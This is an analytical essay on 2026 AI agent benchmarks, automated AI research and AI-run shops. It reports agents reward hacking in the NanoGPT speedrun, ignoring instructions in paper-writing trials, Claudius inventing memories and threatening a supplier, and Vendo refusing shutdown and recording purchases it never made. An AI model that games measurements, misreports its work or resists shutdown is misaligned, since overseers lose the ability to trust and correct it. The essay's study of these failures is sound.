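In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim through an outdated web portal. It reads a guide to the company's rules, searches an email account for receipts, checks them against a bank account, and finds the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim. A second model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

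The researchers built their own copies of 31 web services so that every run starts under the same conditions. They score the state of the computer at the end of each task, using an average of 27 checkpoints. Ordinary programs do most of the checking, but a language model decides about 12% of the total score, judging matters such as whether an email suits its context. Two people completed each task to confirm it was solvable, and the researchers looked for ways to cheat. In a task about the shortest walking route, for example, a program that checked only the stops along the way would give credit for a driving route.

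The tasks may sound more professional than they are, since about 90% came from a small group of trained annotators. The annotators drew on their own work experience and learned unfamiliar trades from tutorials, manuals and experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores. The full-completion ("binary") score counts a task only if the agent satisfies every checkpoint. The partial-credit score averages how much of each task the agent got right.

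| Agent | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions at once | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 18.5% | 49.3% | about $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions at once | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions at once | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

At these rates, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for each task it finished, and someone would still have had to check which tasks it had finished. The models did much better on shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that took a person under 45 minutes, but none of the models the researchers plotted finished any that took a person longer than 163 minutes.

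The agents usually failed because they forgot conditions in the request, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They seldom failed because they couldn't use the mouse or write code. Finding and fixing their own mistakes could have kept errors from accumulating over 318 steps, but they spent less than 7% of their effort on it.

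Guessing also makes some confirmation rules less reliable. A developer can write software that stops before every payment, but a rule to ask about ambiguous receipts works only if the agent notices the ambiguity. Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks tested whether agents asked the user at the right time, so its estimate of how often they do is rough.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score appears to include partial credit, whereas the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 achieved in June counts only tasks finished in full, so the two figures probably don't show that success rates more than tripled in three months. OpenAI also reported 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a much more plausible improvement on GPT-5.5's 49.5% with partial credit than on its 13.0% for full completion.

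The two measures can differ greatly. An agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get 96% partial credit but complete no tasks. Nor can one measure be calculated from the other. The last three rows of the table have almost the same partial credit, but their full-completion scores range from 13.0% to 18.5%.

A fairer comparison for Astra is with Opus 4.8's partial credit of 54.8%, which reduces the gain from 52 points to about 18. Even that may not be exact, because OpenAI ran its own test, and OSWorld 2.0 scores can come from quite different setups. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, let its agent use a command line as well as the screen, unlike most of the official entries. It also used the agent's own model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the judge and simulated user, whereas OSWorld 2.0 used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

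The improvement in speed is easier to interpret because OpenAI compared two of its own models. It estimated by simulation that Astra would take about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, Sol, about 75. Astra was also more accurate, but neither figure measures how many expense claims were ready to submit.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that its November model scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. This comparison needs similar care because these are also partial-credit scores, and they cover 122 tasks for OpenAI's model but 113 for Anthropic's. Only about a third of the benchmark's public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, so it doesn't mainly test how well agents operate a screen.

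### Whether computer use is catching up with software

In 2025, METR compared nine existing benchmarks and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Because the two were growing at similar rates, METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. If both kept growing at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same.

METR considered whether poor mouse control explained the short horizons on OSWorld, since the OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which agents read the page's structure and don't have to aim a cursor. METR also had only each agent's overall score on OSWorld, so it had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as it did on software tasks.

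A rough estimate for 2026 again assumes that the median task represents the whole benchmark. Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified then implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 implies about 20 minutes. METR estimated the software horizon of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, which is 36 to 60 times as long. By this estimate, the gap between the computer-use and software horizons had hardly narrowed by June 2026, and Opus 4.8's own gap may well have been wider, since it is the newer model.

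The calculation is very uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone, 5.3 to 66 hours, allows any ratio from about 16 to 330. The 20-minute figure may also be too high, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes.

Astra's horizon for checkable software tasks is reportedly about a 40-hour work week. If its computer-use horizon is a fortieth of that, or one hour, it should fully complete about 40% of tasks of OSWorld 2.0's median length. A full-completion score well above 40% would be good evidence that computer use is catching up, but Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so it doesn't show whether that is happening.

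### Everyday tasks and the personal agents of late 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI published a test that its page *LifeVal* describes as measuring how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, from finding childcare to government paperwork. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people on the help they wanted. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote tasks, the personal background the model would receive, and the criteria for a good result, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. They had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like; for example, anyone who proposed a financial planning task needed several years' experience of working with a financial adviser.

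The Korean forum post *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026) gives the results for all 169 tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%. OpenAI scored the results itself, and its announcement included neither the full list of tasks nor the grading method, so outsiders can't repeat the test or try other companies' models on it. They also can't tell whether people or a model applied the users' criteria.

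The scores average the credit from several attempts at each task, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that an agent completed 80% of the tasks. OpenAI's examples also have above-average scores. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% on organising volunteers before a flood and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent with diabetes.

OpenAI had used LifeVal for a year to decide what to improve, so some of the 31-point rise may reflect practice on this kind of task. The improvement can still help someone who needs a kindergarten, but it may not carry over to errands that nobody in the survey mentioned. The 0.6-point difference between GPT-5.6 and Astra could easily be noise, and GPT-5.6 cost about half as much to run. Astra's clearer lead on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that it improved more at long computer tasks than at the errands in LifeVal.

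Companies were already selling agents for such errands. Meta launched its Muse agent in September, and Americans downloaded it 10 million times in 40 days, according to an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower reported by HeadTopics. That same month, OpenAI introduced Dots, which it says can handle long jobs in the background, and Anthropic announced Claude Duet in October. The download figure shows that many people were curious about Muse, but not how many let it buy anything or were pleased with the result. The demonstrations are no better evidence of use. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it could fill out forms and navigate websites, "often at superhuman speed", and the company showed reporters a video that Fortune (2026) described as seamless but staged.

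Launch coverage of these newer products focuses much more on what they can do than on which steps they still leave to the user. When an agent works in the background, the user may not be there to confirm an order. The agent can wait, but then finishing in 40 minutes instead of 75 makes little difference to a user who doesn't check until evening. Alternatively, the developer can let users approve some actions in advance, such as any grocery order under $100.

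A user who sets such a limit still chooses the goal and the most the agent can lose, but no longer checks each item. Experienced Claude Code users also often turned off approval requests, but they could usually watch the work and reverse a bad edit. A user whose agent shops in the background may not discover a mistake until the groceries arrive.

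## Agents doing AI research

AI companies also use agents to develop the next generation of AI. A mistake in this work can be harder to notice than a wrong item in a grocery order, because a badly designed experiment may still produce a believable number. Success also matters more, because agents that speed up AI research help build their own successors. OpenAI calls this process recursive self-improvement (RSI). In its full form, an AI system would design and train its successor with no people involved, and so decide what the successor was like.

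Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have gone that far. Both have published figures on how much research work their agents do, and OpenAI has also estimated how often the agents succeed.

### How OpenAI decides whether an agent succeeded

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company now had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

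OpenAI's evidence came from everyday work rather than a test. The company has records of most coding-agent use in its research organisation, where it counts everyone as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It used another agent to classify how tasks had turned out, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the reported success rate substantially. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 40, and have unclear results on the other 20, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omitted tasks probably include many that depend on judgment, because a doubtful choice of experiment is harder to classify than a crashed program.

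The September figures counted a task as a success even if someone had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November), estimated how often agents succeeded without help. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

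Human help raises these completion rates considerably. If both reports classified tasks the same way, an unassisted rate of 13% in March suggests that agents completed more than 26% of the longer tasks when people could step in. In October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks that take a person most of a working day, so the claim about the research intern doing tasks of a few days depends heavily on the words "under human direction".

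### Which research tasks agents do well

The November success rates varied much more between kinds of work than between the two task lengths. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, a Russian technology site, 2026) and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (TechRadar).

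| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some rows cover whole phases of research and others cover single tasks, so they may overlap. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

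Coding agents do worst at writing new serving code, even though it is a kind of coding. The agents that ported Bun had an old version to copy and more than a million checks, but new serving code has no such original. It also has to be fast as well as correct, and a program can pass its tests and still waste a lot of expensive hardware. Monitoring a training run mostly means reading charts and logs and reporting anything unusual. This may take a person hours because the run takes hours, so the task could look harder than it is.

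### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the models as the models improved. Because the kinds of work differ so much, that change alone could shift the average substantially.

Suppose a team gives its agents 100 tasks in March, 20 to monitor training runs and 80 to write serving code. At the success rates in the table, the agents complete about 36. By October the team has learned what agents are good at, so it gives them 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks, and they complete about 57. The overall success rate has risen by more than half, although the agents are no better at either job.

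Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Its September report sorted the text that agents produced by type of work and found notable growth between January and August in technical help and the monitoring of runs. Those two kinds of work had the highest success rates in November.

Delegation can also lower the success rate. A researcher who trusts an agent more will give it harder tasks, and some of the new failures will be on tasks that nobody would have tried to delegate in March. People also learn to write clearer instructions, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. OpenAI could separate these effects from improvements in the models by giving each new model the same old tasks, much as METR does with its suite. The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't mean that the agents became twice as good, but changes in delegation probably don't explain all of it, because METR's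 tests also showed rapid improvement.

The same caution applies to the Google DeepMind data behind Ramez Naam's nine-minute horizon and to any other record of tasks that employees chose to delegate.

### How much OpenAI's researchers rely on agents

By October, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up from about $1,500 in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

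OpenAI also measures use in agent-workdays of eight hours of agent running time each. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents working at the same time, and not three days of human research. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a fault in the training data. By October, according to iXBT, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once.

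The staff value this help highly. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, reports that in another internal poll 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Still, the answers suggest that an agent can be very useful even if it fails more than half of the longer tasks, provided that trying takes the researcher little effort and failures are easy to recognise.

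OpenAI's researchers reported that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. They also reported that agents still have trouble planning experiments and writing good code.

### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. Those who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they named and said models had only helped carry the ideas out. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.

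Pre-training researchers answered differently about the later GPT-6.2 Astra, describing how they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes how a model behaves, credited people with all the ideas they named.

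This change is small, and the evidence for it is the memories of a few people. Credit for an idea is hard to divide even between two human colleagues, and employees may overrate their own part or want to praise their company's product. Still, one would expect to see this kind of change early if agents were moving from carrying out research to shaping it. OpenAI has since classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement under its safety rules, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

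Researchers still thought they were better than the models at choosing which ideas are worth testing. They complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", poor work that someone has to read closely before the company uses a lot of computing power on it. One pre-training researcher agreed that humans had this advantage but had no confidence that it would last long.

Whether an agent is a tool depends partly on what kind of idea it contributed. Codex suggested how to make a training method work after OpenAI's staff had decided to build a better model and to look for such a method. So Codex chose some of the more important steps toward a goal that the staff had set.

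### What Anthropic means when Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

In ordinary English, whoever leads a project decides what it is for. By Anthropic's definition, the agent that replaced the shop's payment library overnight would have led that work, although the developer chose the goal, the folder and the tests. "Carried out most of" would be more accurate than "led".

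Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the models rated their own kind of work too highly, the figure would be inflated in every month, and if newer versions gave higher ratings than older ones, the growth would be exaggerated too. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a change in how the models rate, but the exact level is less reliable.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared either. OpenAI counts successes among the tasks that people gave to agents, while Anthropic estimates a share of all its research and development. If a lab had 100 tasks of equal size, gave ten to agents and got five good results, the agents would have a 50% success rate but would have done 5% of the work.

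### METR's investigation at Anthropic

All these numbers describe the work that goes into research, not how fast the research advances. METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic trying to find out whether the research itself was moving faster. Its staff examined unreleased models' test scores, records of computing power and headcount, internal surveys and other data, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, includes long extracts from METR's report.

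METR estimated, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

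Much of that estimate depends on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models' scores raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9. They also make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old rate, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from the released models alone.

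METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute more quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty. This is a share of the extra speed, not of the research as a whole. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that.

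The acceleration is better established than its proposed cause. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when it began. METR also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models improved at other tasks.

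Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, partly because of the small sample and earlier research showing that people estimate such effects badly.

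The polls and the index can still be consistent. If agents made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that progress depends on, and no faster at the rest, overall progress would be about twice as fast. The other 45% might consist of waiting for training runs to finish or deciding what their results mean.

Outsiders can't check how METR chose between the possible causes. In return for access, METR let Anthropic redact anything in the report, which ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose what kind of access it had, that there were redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid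 Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and might have welcomed the news that its products improve one another. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also made a less flattering finding, that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

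OpenAI's index shows much less sign of a change. The company's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version than on the original. So its measured progress was at most slightly faster than the industry's recent trend, even though its agents' unassisted success rate on research tasks roughly doubled over the same period. The two companies may really differ, one of the indexes may be misleading, or a higher success rate may take time to produce better models.

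### Two papers that the original authors rejected

We can't tell from the companies' data what an agent would do with a whole research project, because their researchers rarely give an agent one. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with what they call shadow evaluations, which they describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The essay appeared in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, and the result supports their view that AI is a normal technology.

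The team asked the researchers behind two AI papers that were not yet public to write down the papers' main research questions. It then gave agents those questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days to produce a paper. The agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The people who reviewed the results had spent months on the same questions.

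The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. Both papers got a clear rejection. Kirgis and colleagues then spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why.

The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, so a lack of ideas was not the main trouble. But the agents tested these ideas on poor or artificial data, got discouraging results and dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They used AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running better experiments. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They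 also ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and the time to spend on exploration.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results, so the failure wasn't limited to one company's model. Stronger models have appeared since, and some of the faults look easier to fix than others. A scaffold can remind an agent of its remaining budget, but it is much harder to write a rule for when a disappointing first result should end a line of research and when it only means the data were bad.

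### What $10,000 buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR compared agents with people on a much narrower research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes how METR put a price on that progress.

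METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs about $2,500. METR then had several models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

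The comparison produces what METR calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same gain. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it, because they tend to find the cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress as they spend more.

The estimated horizons ran from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, human researchers would have gained about 4% for $10,000. Hiring a person would therefore have been the better choice with $10,000 to spend, though the best agent might have been the better choice with $2,000.

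The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5, but considered most of the rest adjustments of settings. The agents also tried reward hacking several times, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish. That improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice.

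This experiment is already dated, since METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, and its estimate of human costs is very rough. But it helps explain why agents don't always succeed on problems that are easy to check. The speedrun has a clear score, and agents still ran out of good ideas after spending a few thousand dollars. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR have a model of this pattern, which futureecon summarises in *Does AI speed up research?*. In the model, an agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. It may find apples that people had missed, but it can't reach the higher ones, so the gains from using it fall off sharply until a better robot arrives.

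### Faster research in a direction that people choose

Agents can fail at writing a paper and still double the pace of a company's research. The post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the failure tells us little about the speedup, because people and AI systems can do research together and use the strengths of each. The aim of working together is to shorten the time between having an idea and learning whether it works.

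At OpenAI, agents have cut the time it takes to test some experimental tools from several days to one. A researcher who used to test one idea a week might then test three or four, using the early failures to choose what to try next, even if the agent suggested none of the ideas. Anthropic staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's speedrun comparison did not include people working with agents, and METR cautions that in some of its earlier work people with AI did worse than people without it.

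How much agents speed up research depends on what they leave for people to do. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this with the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Gwern's argument about the slow human in the loop is a special case, in which AI would help instantly with everything else and researchers would spend the whole day choosing and judging experiments. OpenAI expects its own bottlenecks to move towards the tasks that are hardest to automate.

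So far people have kept those tasks. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning, and the company's staff set research priorities, judged results and decided which models to release. This is close to the piecemeal automation Drexler expected in 2019.

The human share could shrink without anyone deciding to give it up. With 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, a person who spent eight hours only supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work, so most of what an agent tries and abandons will go unread. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, bad data led the agents to discard directions that experts found impressive. A supervisor who saw only the finished paper would have chosen among the remaining options without knowing that an agent had discarded others.

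People can still decide to stop a line of research, as people at OpenAI did in August when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company restricted work on Astra to more secure systems, and over the following week the computing power it gave to reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase in computing power for those models offset about 85% of the drop.

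## Agents given a business or a freelance job

OpenAI's researchers give their agents one task after another, so no agent has to remember for a month what its work is for. A shopkeeper has to, because the job of making a profit is never finished, and the shopkeeper must keep working out what it requires as stock runs out and customers complain. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has given agents goals of this kind in an office shop, a simulated vending business and a boutique in San Francisco.

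### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month around the start of April 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Its full history would not have fit in its context window, so it kept notes on balances and plans.

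People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge, and Claudius's instructions listed an hourly rate for their labour. The staff also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, so the first phase didn't test how an agent would deal with real suppliers.

Claudius quickly found sellers of unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful substances, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value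 fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell below cost.

Employees also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. One questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to get rid of the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal after noticing that it was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting, also invented, at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's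 joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or why it ended. The recovery is not very reassuring, because Claudius returned to work with the help of a second false memory.

### What improved the shop

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software to track customers and orders, and it could see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic still didn't let it make payments, so that a person would check every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, but it still couldn't reliably make a profit on some of its most popular items.

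Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping steps, so we can't tell from its profit figures how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery dates got later, but both became more realistic. Stricter instructions also reduced unwise discounts, and it helped that many customers had by then grown tired of asking for deals.

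Adding a supervising agent helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the whole sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Cash's supervision.

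Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Copies of one model also reviewed each other's work in the Bun port, but there a compiler and a test suite checked the work too. Cash had no comparable check on whether a refund was justified. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was more successful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

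People still had to correct the agents' decisions. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to make them its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff was now the real chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to reverse the decision.

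Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The reporters also forged company documents and board minutes, which persuaded the chief executive agent to make everything free. Most businesses would face fewer such attempts, but any business that lets an agent set prices will attract some people who try the same thing.

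### From a fridge to a boutique

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more optimistic. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson runs the company that builds these systems, and the article gives no accounts to support his claim.

The same article describes a trial of another Andon agent, Vendo, which took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that one of them gave it. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. A shop that any customer could close would be badly designed, so this refusal is less ominous than it sounds. The more important test is whether the agent would obey its operator.

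Vendo did worse when dozens of requests arrived together. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent is good at a single task but struggles with a hundred at once.

Andon Labs' most public experiment is Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, says the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave $100,000 and a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to run the shop at a profit. Luna found contractors to fit out the shop, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants, hired two people at $22 to $24 an hour and wrote their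 employee handbook.

Some of Luna's other decisions were poor. It kept ordering candles in every size and scent. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days.

The early loss came to about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day and one worker costs $184 for eight hours, which leaves $66 for stock and everything else. The estimate is therefore plausible only if the $500 is what remains after buying stock.

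KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The founders took on the lease, so they may be responsible for some of the losses. A human manager might also have struggled with that rent, and there is no similar human-run shop to compare it with.

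In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and acted only after someone reminded it. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and people at the company handle personnel matters, so a person presumably had to carry out the dismissal.

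Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. At Andon Market, the AI does make most daily decisions, including what to sell and whom to hire, which gives it far more to decide than a coding agent usually has. But the founders chose the shop's purpose and budget, so it is not a counterexample to Drexler's view.

### A simulated year of vending

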